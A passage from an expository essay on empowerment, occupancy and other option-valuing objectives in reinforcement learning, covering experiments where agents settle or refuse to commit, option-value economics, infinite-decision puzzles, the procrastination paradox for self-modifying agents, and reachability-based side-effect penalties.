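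Kiefer, who argues for a rival theory, active inference, objects that this depends on how the designer models death. A real organism that dies breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which increases entropy, so an agent that seeks entropy ought to seek death. The simulated agent avoids death only because the designer separated it from its environment and gave dead agents no choice of action. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the empowerment-maximising agent that kept its bicycle from falling.

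### Two comparisons with empowerment

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the two objectives in a world of four rooms, each 5 by 5 cells, with small openings between them and food in one corner of each room. The agent could move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, or stay. It lost one unit of energy at every step and died when it had none left. The occupancy agent visited every location unless the food supplied little energy. When its energy ran low, it went to the food with little or no variation in its route.

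The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, followed the greedy rule and broke ties at random. It started with 30 units of energy in the middle of a room. It favoured the middle, went to the food when its energy was low, and kept alternating between these two places.

In another test, the agents controlled a cart with a pole on top. An attempt ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The empowerment agent considered sequences of three pushes, each lasting a fifth of a second, and kept the pole close to upright. Because that position is unstable, the agent had to keep correcting the pole, but its movements were highly predictable. Their slight randomness came from errors in its empowerment estimates. The occupancy agent used much more of the track and constantly swung the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to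 dancing.

They also tested agents that received a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive. On the cart, this survival agent kept the pole close to upright, as far as possible from falling. In a simulated four-legged robot, the survival agent hardly moved for long periods, while the occupancy agent walked, jumped and spun. Agents that aim only to survive can therefore settle as empowerment agents do, because they also have no reason to leave a safe place.

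The occupancy agent's behaviour was varied but still purposeful. In one experiment it played a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach food. It often lured the cat around an obstacle, clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, and then ate. An agent with the survival reward circled clockwise about 90 per cent of the time.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, a 2026 follow-up by Manolis Mylonas and Rubén Moreno-Bote, uses a 5-by-5 grid that the agent cannot fully observe, with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source fills and empties at random. The agent can tell whether a source is full only by going there, and otherwise relies on an estimate of how likely it is to be full. The agent can store up to 30 units of energy, and a full source supplies 15.

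The occupancy agent visited both food sources in 94 per cent of its runs and made 13.3 trips between them per 1,000 steps. It roamed widely when it had more than about half its maximum energy and headed for food more directly when it had less. The empowerment agent, which again looked five steps ahead, went to one source and explored only the area around it.

The detailed figures compare the occupancy agent with an active inference agent. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty. A parameter $d$ sets how consistently the active inference agent takes the action it rates best.

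| | Occupancy | Active inference, $d = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Share of time on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Share of time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

At this setting the two agents survived for about equally long. At $d = 10$, the active-inference agent spent 99.8 per cent of its time on a single food source and survived for 4,883 steps on average. It travelled more at $d = 0.5$ and survived for an average of 539 steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe the empowerment agent as qualitatively similar to the active-inference agent. If that similarity extends to survival, settling next to food may be a good way to stay alive.

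### How much the comparisons show

Moreno-Bote co-wrote both papers and helped develop the principle they favour. The papers mainly measure how varied the agents' behaviour is. The occupancy agent maximises something very close to this, so it would be surprising if it lost. The empowerment agent would probably win if the papers instead measured the average number of states within reach. The experiments clearly show that the two objectives lead to different behaviour, but not that varied behaviour is better, since someone who wants to keep a pole balanced would choose the empowerment agent.

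The agents also differ in how they plan. In both grid worlds the occupancy agent had a discount factor of 0.99, equivalent to looking about 100 steps ahead, and found the best long-run policy. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead and chose greedily. In the 2026 grid the food sources are eight steps apart, so when the empowerment agent was at one, it could not take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge this and explain that a horizon of 10 would have required much more computation than the other two methods.

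A longer horizon might not have made the agent travel more, however. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid can get from any cell to any other in at most eight steps. At horizon 10 it could reach all 25 cells from anywhere, so if only position counted, every cell would have the same empowerment, 4.64 bits. Any differences would have to come from the agent's energy and its observations of the food.

Energy may also explain why the agent stayed near a corner. In five steps it can reach all 25 cells from the centre but only 19 from a corner, so position alone would favour the centre. But the calculation also counted ending in the same cell with more or less energy as two outcomes, and an agent near food can choose between them by eating or not.

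Kiefer criticises the earlier experiments because the agents could observe everything and because $\beta$ was usually zero, so only the variety of actions counted. The 2026 study deals with the first objection but keeps $\beta$ at zero. This is a weakness because an agent can then earn its reward without affecting anything. For example, a robot pressing random keys on an unplugged keyboard earns as much reward as a robot typing on a working keyboard.

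A positive $\beta$ also rewards varied outcomes, which can make noise attractive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent there jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. Agents with a higher $\beta$ spent more time in that room, while far-sighted agents spent less because they could not reliably get food there. In a different experiment, a positive $\beta$ led to behaviour that looks generous. An agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with $\beta = 0$ and nearly all the time with $\beta = 1$, because a free pet made the future more varied.

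Repetitive behaviour also differs from inactivity. The agent in the four rooms kept itself alive without being rewarded for eating, and the one on the cart kept the pole from falling. But neither agent had a reason to do anything else once it could stay alive with many options open, so an owner who wanted useful work from it would have to supply another goal.

### Skills that hardly move

Research on *unsupervised skill discovery*, which trains agents to behave in several distinct ways without a task, has a similar problem. In 2018 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published a method called Diversity Is All You Need, or DIAYN. At the start of each run, the agent receives a randomly drawn skill number $z$. A second network then tries to guess this number from the states that the agent visits. The agent's reward is

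$$r = \log_2 q(z|s) - \log_2 p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill and $q(z|s)$ is the probability that the network gives it after seeing state $s$. With eight equally likely skills, the agent earns 3 bits when the network is certain and correct. DIAYN also encourages varied actions within each skill, so that the skills differ in the states they reach.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* shows how an agent can earn this reward while staying close to its starting point. Suppose it starts at the centre of a circle and senses its exact position. Each of its eight skills can be a tiny step into a different eighth of the circle, which is enough for the network to identify every skill. Walking further would not increase the reward, which is already at its maximum of 3 bits. If the network's input covers several steps at once, a robot can also earn the reward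 by waving its arms in eight recognisable patterns.

The cause is the same as in the notebook example. Mutual information measures how well we can tell outcomes apart, so if the sensors are precise enough, outcomes a millimetre apart score as high as outcomes a kilometre apart. The article suggests adding a reward for novelty, such as the distance between the agent's state and other states in its recent experience, so that skills get more reward as they spread out. It also suggests adding a second level of control that chooses among the skills, and measuring empowerment over these larger choices.

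These remedies can also fail. If a programmer rescales the novelty scores for each new batch of runs, small differences between increasingly similar runs still look large, so the agent may keep earning a high reward as its behaviour becomes less varied. The article supports its remedies with arguments and small examples, and the experiments to test its wider programme have only been proposed. Static skills have been a known risk of this kind of objective since its early years, and designers still have to add something to the objective to avoid them.

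### When every state scores the same

An agent can settle only if some states score higher than others. In the five-cell corridor, a longer horizon removes these differences:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable in 3 steps | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Empowerment, horizon 3 | 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2 |
| Cells reachable in 4 steps | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
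| Empowerment, horizon 4 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

At horizon 3, the agent has a reason to leave the end cells but no reason to prefer any one of the three middle cells. At horizon 4, it can walk from one end to the other, so every cell scores 2.32 bits and the agent has no reason to move.

The same happens in any deterministic world where the agent can stay where it is and can reach every state from every other within the horizon of $n$ steps. It can arrive early and wait, so wherever it starts, it can be in any of the world's $N$ states after exactly $n$ steps. Every state therefore has an empowerment of $\log_2 N$ bits, and a longer horizon doesn't change this.

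An agent can be indifferent between states without being able to reach all of them. On the endless grid, every cell has the same score because its surroundings are the same. Two locked rooms of the same size and shape would also have the same score, although the agent could never get from one to the other.

Salge and colleagues describe the problem in the 10-by-10 maze. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell scores the same 6.64 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods who acted through human fighters in the Trojan War. In their analogy, beings that know everything and can do everything find no structure in the world, and need avatars with limited knowledge and power to interact with it meaningfully. They conclude that empowerment can guide an agent only if its actions or senses are limited.

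Sensors that record too much lead to the same result. Suppose the agent in the corridor remembers every action as well as sensing its position. At horizon 2, all nine action sequences have different outcomes, even those that end in the same cell. Every cell scores $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, because the agent is now counting its own action sequences, which are the same nine everywhere. This can happen by accident in simulations of continuous worlds if the designer adds too little noise.

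Rounding an agent's position can create preferences that correspond to nothing in the world. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a uniform line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 it can reach only positions that round to 1. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 and 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it appears to have more options there. An agent that maximised empowerment calculated from these rounded positions would settle on the boundary between two whole numbers.

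An observer might easily mistake an indifferent agent's behaviour for a preference. If the agent breaks ties by taking the first action on its list and that action is "left", it walks to the left wall and stays there. If it estimates empowerment from samples, its estimates will differ slightly between states even when the true scores are equal, and it will move towards the states with higher estimates.

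Under the maximum occupancy principle, the best policy in open space, where nothing limits the agent's actions or threatens its life, is a random walk, because every state offers the same variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested a variant that rewards the agent for choosing as evenly as possible among its available actions. A living agent gets the best possible score by acting at random, and a dead agent gets the same score because it has only one action. The agent was therefore indifferent between life and death, acted at random and died very quickly. An agent that has settled at a peak of empowerment would at least avoid states with no options.

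### What keeps an agent moving

**A limited energy supply** can make a settled agent leave if it looks far enough ahead. Suppose the corridor agent uses one unit of energy per step, even when it stays still, and cannot move once it has none left. A charger in cell 1 refills its battery to ten units. At horizon 2, the agent goes to the middle and stays there until it has two units left. The charger is two steps away, so the agent must leave immediately to reach it. But staying and moving in either direction all lead to states from which it can reach three cells, so all three actions score 1.58 bits. If the agent breaks the tie at random, it reaches the charger one time in three and otherwise runs out of energy.

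At horizon 4, the same agent wanders while it has plenty of energy, because all cells have the same score. As its energy falls, cells too far from the charger score lower. This steers the agent back to the charger, which it always reaches in time.

In the experiments, energy limits made agents move only as far as the food. The four-room agent travelled between the food and the middle of a room, and the agent on the 5-by-5 grid hardly had to travel because it stayed next to a food source. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a world where an agent's movements become weaker and more erratic as its energy falls, so its empowerment declines well before it dies. Researchers could then compare how long agents play with a controllable toy when hunger affects their movements and when it doesn't.

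An agent at an unstable equilibrium has to keep moving to stay there, but it can still settle near one state. In the cart experiment, every correction served to keep the pole near the position with the highest empowerment. If the agent had a brake that locked the pole upright and that it could release at any time, it could stop moving and keep its options open.

**A changing world** can turn a good place into a bad one. The agents in the block world had to act when lava spread towards them, but a few ended up on a one-block island and did nothing further. On the 5-by-5 grid, the food supply changed constantly, and the empowerment agent still stayed near one source. Evidently, change makes an agent move only when it leaves the agent's present place worse than another place within its horizon.

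Other agents could be a more lasting source of change, since they compete for good places and make outcomes harder to predict. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that they don't provide this change if they are submissive or behave too regularly, or if the agents divide the territory so that each has its own toy. The two linked pendulums are an example of submission, since the stronger one usually stood upright and held the other down.

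An agent may learn that another state has more options than it thought, but empowerment alone gives it little reason to explore. The pendulum agent that had to learn the dynamics explored because Jung and colleagues had added a bonus for uncertainty, and learning delayed its settling but did not prevent it.

Limited horizons and senses prevent indifference, but they do so by creating the peaks in empowerment where agents settle. The corridor has a single best cell at horizon 2 and none at horizon 4. On the endless grid, the agent has somewhere to go only if it can sense the pushable box and is close enough to it.

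No choice of horizon avoids both problems for a greedy agent in a finite, deterministic world where it can always remain in exactly the same state. The agent never has to accept a lower score because it can stay where it is, and in a finite world its score cannot keep rising forever. Once the score stops rising for good, the agent either stays in one state or drifts among states with equal scores.

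## Does an agent that values options ever use one?

An agent that has settled in the middle of a corridor loses little if someone pushes it to one end, because it can walk back. But delivering a parcel or signing a contract gives up some options for good, so an agent that refuses to commit never takes such steps.

Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors that lock behind it if it enters. One room is worth 10 and the other is worth 0, and each door is equally likely to lead to the room worth 10. The robot can also stay in the hall indefinitely.

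From the hall, the robot can be in any of three places one step later, so its empowerment there is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Inside either room it can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is 0 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore always stays in the hall, even after learning which room is worth 10, just as the other robot kept its parcel.

A robot with a short horizon might go through a locking door if it could reach enough places from the other side. If one room had four alcoves, the robot could reach five places from inside it in one step, which gives 2.32 bits of empowerment, and at horizon 1 it would enter. At horizon 2, however, it could reach seven places from the hall, including the alcoves, which gives 2.81 bits, so it would stay in the hall. More generally, in any finite, deterministic world where the robot can wait and its horizon is long enough to cover everything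 it could ever reach, an irreversible step always lowers its empowerment, because the robot can no longer reach at least the place it came from.

A robot that maximises expected value behaves differently. With a discount factor of 0.9, its choices are as follows.

| What the robot knows | Enter now | Wait one step, then enter | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will learn next step which room is good | 5 | 9 | Wait |
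| It already knows which room is good | 10 | 9 | Enter |
| It will never find out | 5 | 4.5 | Enter |

This robot also values its options, but only while it expects to learn something that will help it choose between them.

### When waiting is worth it

Economists analysed this kind of waiting in the 1970s, mainly to decide when to build on wild land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered an authority that could develop an area now or preserve it for the time being. Development could not be undone, and the authority would later learn more about what the area was worth. They showed that the authority should be more reluctant to develop than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, even if it doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

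*Quasi-option value* is the extra value of waiting that comes from information due to arrive later. In the hall, waiting is worth 9 if the robot will learn which room is good and 4.5 if it won't, so the quasi-option value is 4.5. The robot's net gain from waiting is only 4, because entering immediately is worth 5. Like Kreps's value of flexibility, quasi-option value depends on what the agent will know when it chooses.

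Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They argue that waiting can be valuable when the investor can't fully recover the cost, the future payoff is uncertain, and the investor can postpone the decision while learning more.

One of their examples is a factory that costs \$1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for \$200 now. Next year the price will either rise to \$300 or fall to \$100, with equal chances, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now gives an expected profit of \$600, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours building. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth \$773. Waiting is worth more only because the investor avoids owning a factory if the price falls. After a year the investor has nothing more to learn, and either builds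 at once or gives up the idea.

The robot in the hall can calculate how much delay the information is worth. If the answer will arrive in six steps, waiting is worth $0.9^6 \times 10$, or 5.3, and the robot should wait. If it will take seven steps, waiting is worth 4.8 and the robot should guess. Even an imperfect hint due at the next step is worth waiting for if it is right more than 56 per cent of the time.

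If the answer has the same probability of arriving at every step, the robot should wait when that probability is above one in nine. With a probability of one in five, it has about a 1 per cent chance of still being in the hall after 20 steps. But if the robot is wrong and no answer is coming, it will wait forever unless it revises its estimate, even though its goal is ordinary. A robot that lowered its estimate after each step without an answer would eventually guess.

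Waiting can also end even if new information never stops arriving. Dixit and Pindyck consider a project whose value keeps fluctuating. If the value has no upward trend, fluctuates by about 20 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent, the investor should go ahead once the project is worth twice its cost. The value will keep changing, but by then the investor would lose more by delaying than they would gain by learning more. If the value is instead expected to grow at the discount rate, waiting costs nothing, so the threshold is infinite and the investor never invests.

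### Mixing reward with empowerment

A designer might want a robot that does its job and also keeps its options open. The obvious method is to add the two objectives together. Suppose the robot knows which room is good. Let each step in the hall pay $w \times 1.58$, where $w$ is the weight on empowerment, and let entering the good room pay 10 once. The value of staying in the hall forever is

$$H = \frac{1.58\,w}{1-\gamma}$$

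If the robot waits $k$ steps and then enters, it gets

$$(1-\gamma^k)\,H + \gamma^k \times 10$$

This is a weighted average of $H$ and 10. If 10 is larger, the robot does best with $k = 0$ and enters at once. If $H$ is larger, each extra step of waiting brings the average closer to $H$, so the robot never enters. No weight makes it best to wait for a while and then enter. With a discount factor of 0.9, the switch between entering at once and never entering occurs at $w = 0.63$.

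Until it knows which room is good, a robot with a weight of 0.7 could look exactly like a sensible one waiting for information. They behave differently only once the information arrives, when the sensible robot enters the good room and the other stays where it is.

The threshold also depends heavily on how patient the robot is:

| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
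| Threshold for $w$ if the room pays 10 once | 3.15 | 0.63 | 0.063 | 0.0063 |
| Threshold for $w$ if the room pays 10 at every step | 6.31 | 6.31 | 6.31 | 6.31 |

The hall gives its empowerment bonus at every step, and a patient robot counts nearly all of those steps. A single reward of 10 can't match that total, so as the discount factor approaches 1, even a tiny weight on empowerment keeps the robot in the hall. If the room also gives its reward at every step, patience increases both totals equally and the threshold weight stays the same. Many tasks, such as delivering a parcel, give a reward only once, so a designer who tests a weight on a short-sighted robot and then makes the robot more far-sighted could end up with one that never delivers.

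The designer could avoid this by rewarding changes in empowerment. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding a bonus of the form $\gamma\,\mathfrak{E}(s') - \mathfrak{E}(s)$ never changes which policy is best. In the hall with $w = 1$, entering brings a single penalty of 1.58, while staying brings a penalty of 0.158 at every step, which also adds up to 1.58 after discounting. Because the penalties are equal, they don't affect the choice, and the robot enters. However, empowerment then has no influence on where the robot ends up and can only help it learn faster.

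### Stopping at the mouth of a tunnel

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, combine the two objectives in a different way. They count only the options that are compatible with doing reasonably well at the task:

$$\max_{p(a|s)} I(A;S'|s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A)] \geq \bar{Q}_s$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state it leads to, $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts with sequence $a$ and then acts optimally, and $\bar{Q}_s$ is the minimum expected reward the designer demands. In practice the designer sets a weight $\mu$ on the task, which determines the minimum in each state. Raising $\mu$ makes the agent focus more on its task, the opposite effect to raising $w$.

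They tested this in grid worlds where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. A move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise sent the agent sideways. In a 9-by-9 grid, an agent with $\mu = 0$ maximised only empowerment, and one with $\mu = 128$ took the best route to the goal. At $\mu = 0.25$ the agent always reached the goal, but it went through places with many options when it could. Averaged over the grid, two-step empowerment was 1.93 bits at $\mu = 0$ and fell towards zero as $\mu$ increased, because an agent that has to take the best route usually has only one good choice.

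In another grid, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, and the other routes were much longer. At $\mu = 0.03$ the agent stopped at the tunnel entrance. At $\mu = 0.04$ it stopped one cell further on. At $\mu = 0.17$ it went through and reached the goal from every starting point.

Unlike the robot in the hall, which either enters at once or never moves, this agent can stop halfway because its policy looks only one step ahead when it combines empowerment with the task. A step towards the goal raises the expected reward by about 1, which offsets a loss of roughly 0.03 units of empowerment when $\mu = 0.03$, so the agent stops as soon as the next step would reduce its empowerment by more than that. Catenacci Volpi and Polani had also tried to make the agent's values consistent with its own future behaviour, but the calculation kept oscillating.

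They interpret the stopping as caution. The agent stays somewhere useful both for its present goal and for a new one that might replace it. This would be a good reason to stop if new goals were likely, but the agent has no estimate of how likely they are. It would stop at the tunnel even if its goal were certain never to change.

In a further experiment, the agent started towards one goal in an 18-by-18 grid, and after five to eight steps the goal moved to a random place. An agent with $\mu = 0.03$ took a longer route round a tunnel, while an optimal agent took the shortest route through it. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent that went round did no worse, and perhaps slightly better. Any benefit was small, even though the goal changed in every trial. In a world where goals rarely change, the agent would usually take a longer route without benefiting from it.

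The most encouraging result comes from a grid with two goals. The route to one crossed a cell with an extra penalty, and the route to the other crossed cells where the agent was more likely to slip. Agents with $\mu = 6.7$ and $\mu = 10.2$ both walked up the middle of the grid and chose a goal only where the routes divided. The first accepted the penalty to avoid the slippery cells, and the second went through the slippery cells, as an optimal agent would. Both kept their options open while doing so barely reduced their task performance, then gave one up. Option value acted almost as a tie-breaker because the weight on the task was high.

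### Rewarding options that the agent uses

The 2019 equation that Lucas and Precup restated comes from Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* describes two ways to add empowerment to an ordinary reward. The first uses a weighted sum of the task reward and the equation's reward, which is for influence the agent actually exerts. The second trains a separate policy to maximise influence, then uses the empowerment of each state under that policy as a bonus, which resembles the bonus for standing in the hall.

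The two methods would lead to quite different behaviour in the hall. Suppose the weight on influence is 1 and the good room gives a one-time reward of 10. A robot that receives a bonus for having options never enters, because 1 is above the threshold of 0.63. A robot rewarded for influence must vary its actions to get that reward. Under its best policy, it has a 53 per cent chance of entering the good room at each step and a 47 per cent chance of staying, so it soon goes in. With a weight of 10, the same robot stays 77 per cent of the time, enters the good room 15 per cent of the time and enters the bad room 8 per cent of the time. It still leaves the hall eventually, but one time in three it ends up in the bad room. Rewarding used options gets the robot to commit, but it also means the robot sometimes uses options it would do better to ignore.

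Leibfried and colleagues proved that the first objective gives every state a unique optimal value and that their algorithm converges to these values. They then compared both methods with three standard learning algorithms, DDPG, PPO and SAC, on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ten runs per setting. Both methods learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks. The influence reward also improved a four-legged robot's early performance, and the bonus improved SAC on a one-legged hopper and a humanoid.

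In the final results, the influence method beat DDPG and PPO on every task except the hopper, but it did not consistently beat SAC, and adding the bonus to SAC did not always help. Leibfried and colleagues explain that the reward may be high in states with low empowerment, so the two signals can conflict. They suggest changing the balance between them during training.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether agents refuse to commit, because the simulated robots earn reward at every step for running or staying upright and never have to give up their options to succeed. This is like the safer case of the robot whose room gives reward at every step.

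### The wine that keeps improving

An agent can also put off acting forever when it values options only as a means. The best-known example is from the philosopher John Pollock in 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). He imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever instead of eventually going bad. However long you have waited to drink it, the wine would be better if you waited longer.

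Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 1 if you drink it on the first day, 2 on the second and so on, and you don't mind waiting. Whichever day you choose, the next day would be better, so no day is best. If you follow the rule "wait if tomorrow is better", you wait every day and never drink it. You get 0, which is less than you would get by drinking it on any day.

There is no best day to drink the wine, so a better calculation wouldn't find one. This is true even if the wine's quality has a limit. If it is worth $10 - 10/2^n$ on day $n$, its value approaches 10 but never reaches it. You could then decide to accept anything within 0.01 of the limit, which would let you drink on the tenth day. That rule doesn't work if the quality increases without limit.

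Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, conclude that when no option is best, there is no single answer to what you should do. We can only rank the choices. Drinking on day 20 is better than drinking on day 10, and both are better than never drinking. In one of their related puzzles, a man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell in exchange for two later days in Heaven. At the end of each day in Hell he gets the same offer. It always looks worth accepting, so he spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

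In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She may keep any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking one more never causes her expulsion and gives her more apple. If she applies this reasoning to every piece, she takes them all and has to leave. Arntzenius and colleagues infer that when there are infinitely many choices, it can be rational to turn down an option even though it is better whatever else you choose.

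Aiming for a good result rather than the best one doesn't guarantee that anyone ever drinks the wine. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* says that when no option has the greatest value, morality can demand at most that we nearly maximise value or do enough. But the same encyclopedia's *Infinite time* points out that if a certain amount of value is good enough now, waiting must also be acceptable, since you can produce even more later. A rule of doing enough therefore permits you to wait every day and never drink. *Infinite time* suggests that the only way out is probably to judge the rule you follow instead of each separate act.

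The wine drinker who never drinks gets the worst possible result by their own standard, whereas the empowerment-maximising robot that never leaves the hall gets the best possible result by its own standard.

### The procrastination paradox

The wine at least improves with each delay, but an agent can also delay forever when it gains nothing by waiting. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem, the *procrastination paradox*, in 2013. It grew out of his work with Marcello Herreshoff, introduced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, on AI systems that build or rewrite their own successors.

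*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains the paradox with a button. An agent wants the button pressed at some point but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or it can do nothing and face the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons the same way at every step, and nobody ever presses the button.

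Here a best policy does exist, since the agent gets everything it wants whether it presses the button now or next week. The fault is in the agent's reasoning, where each step relies on the conclusion of the next and none leads it to press the button. A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares this to a proof by induction without a base case.

The same mistake can occur in a Markov decision process. If pressing the button is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the value of the situation should satisfy

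$$V = \max(1,\,V)$$

where the second $V$ is the value of waiting. Any number of at least 1 satisfies this equation. An agent that settles on $V = 1$ rates waiting and pressing as equally good, and if it breaks ties in favour of waiting, it waits forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation becomes $V = \max(1,\,0.9V)$. The only solution is 1, waiting is worth 0.9, and the agent presses the button immediately.

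Fallenstein and Soares study agents that need a proof before they act. Their agent has a default action, here pressing the button, and takes a different one only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To approve of waiting, it must trust that whatever its future self proves is true. If both use the same system of logic, that system must be able to prove, for every statement, "if this statement is provable, then it is true." The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system can prove this about a statement only if it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove it about every statement could therefore prove anything, including that waiting is fine and that 0 equals 1.

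Standard mathematics doesn't include this assumption of self-trust. An agent that reasons with standard mathematics alone can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. But it also can't approve harmless changes to itself if the new version would also decide by that kind of proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent needs to trust its successors enough to justify having them, but if it trusts them too much, it may put off its task forever.

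Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers an endless line of agents that can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device, about the behaviour of agents that also consult it. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and otherwise may choose whether to press it. The oracle can, without contradiction, assign probability 1 to a later agent pressing the button even though no agent ever does.

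The paradox may not matter much in practice, since any real machine will eventually wear out. Another comment on the same post says that it is hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem so unlikely. However, people notice at once that somebody has to press the button, and a method of reasoning that doesn't account for this could fail in other ways too. Demski's *Understanding Trust* continues this line of research with agents that maximise expected utility, and asks which of an agent's properties will persist as it changes itself.

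### What ends the postponement

**Discounting** solves the button problem and often solves the wine problem. If the wine gains 1 point a day and the discount factor is 0.9, its discounted value peaks at 3.49 on days 9 and 10. A more patient drinker with a discount factor of 0.99 should wait until day 99 or 100. But if the wine improves by 20 per cent a day, a discount factor of 0.9 is not enough, because each day of waiting still raises the discounted value by 8 per cent. Dixit and Pindyck found the same condition for investors, who never invest if the project grows as fast as they discount it.

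Discounting also helps an agent that has to trust its successors. Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless series of logical systems in which each can trust the next about a limited class of statements. These are statements that something checkable holds at every time step, such as "the AI never destroys the world". "Somebody will eventually press the button" is not in this class, because no number of steps without a press would refute it. With discounting, rewards in the distant future can add only a small, known amount to the total, so the agent can compare two plans using statements of the permitted kind. It can then approve an unlimited series of rewrites of itself.

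The disadvantage of discounting is that the agent nearly ignores the distant future. A commenter on the reflective oracles post asks whether a wonderful civilisation could ever last long enough that its ending would be almost as good as its continuing. Someone who answers no can't accept discounting as a full solution.

A deadline also gets the agent to act. If the wine merchant collects all undrunk bottles on day 30, you should drink yours on day 29. If the button stops working after step 30, the agent can't leave the last step to anyone else, so it presses the button by then. Fallenstein and Soares mention a similar arrangement in which each version of the agent uses a slightly weaker logic than the one before. An agent that starts at level seven can rewrite itself only seven times, which they don't find very satisfactory.

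The deadline has to stay on the same date. Suppose an agent looks ten days ahead and makes a new plan every morning. On the first day its best plan is to drink the wine on day 11, on the second day it is to drink it on day 12, and so on, so it never drinks the wine. Designers could easily make this mistake when they limit an agent's horizon to prevent endless waiting.

**A binding plan** fixes the date without a merchant. Eve can decide to take the first million pieces of apple and then stop, if she has no way to change her mind. An ordinary intention isn't enough, because after a million pieces the next one will look just as attractive, and if she thinks that her choice won't affect her later ones, she has every reason to take it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve would then have to take every piece. They say that such people suffer because they can't bind themselves, and that this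 is not a failure of rationality.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that we should reject this defence, partly because it has surprising implications for other debates about rational choice. Who is right may not matter much to someone building an agent, because an agent that never acts is useless whether or not we call it rational. In practice, the agent should be able to choose a whole plan and then carry it out.

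The plan also has to be very reliable in Eve's case. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each further piece, independently of the others, she would almost certainly take infinitely many. The same unreliability would help the wine drinker. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of absent-mindedly opening the bottle will almost certainly drink it eventually, after about 1,000 days on average.

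These remedies work for agents whose objective favours the result they are putting off. A robot in the hall with a weight of 0.7 on empowerment would use a binding plan to commit to never entering a room. A fixed deadline helps with this robot, because it stops earning a bonus for keeping its options open when time runs out. It would stay in the hall until the last step and then enter the good room, since entering is worth 10 and staying for one more step earns only 1.1. A robot that maximises only empowerment would still be in the hall when the deadline passed.

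## Do penalties for losing options make agents do nothing?

A robot rewarded for having options may never leave the hall. Designers can instead give a robot an ordinary task and penalise it for losing options, as with the agent that walks round the vase but still breaks eggs for the omelette. This robot does nothing if the penalty is too high and breaks things if it is too low. The approach is practical only if there is a useful range in between and a designer can find it.

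### Measuring lost options

A simple penalty would measure how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent makes a return impossible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore consider every state the agent might want to reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

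$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for distance. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and an unreachable state has 0. Their penalty, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of reachability in the current state $s_t$ compared with the baseline state $s'_t$:

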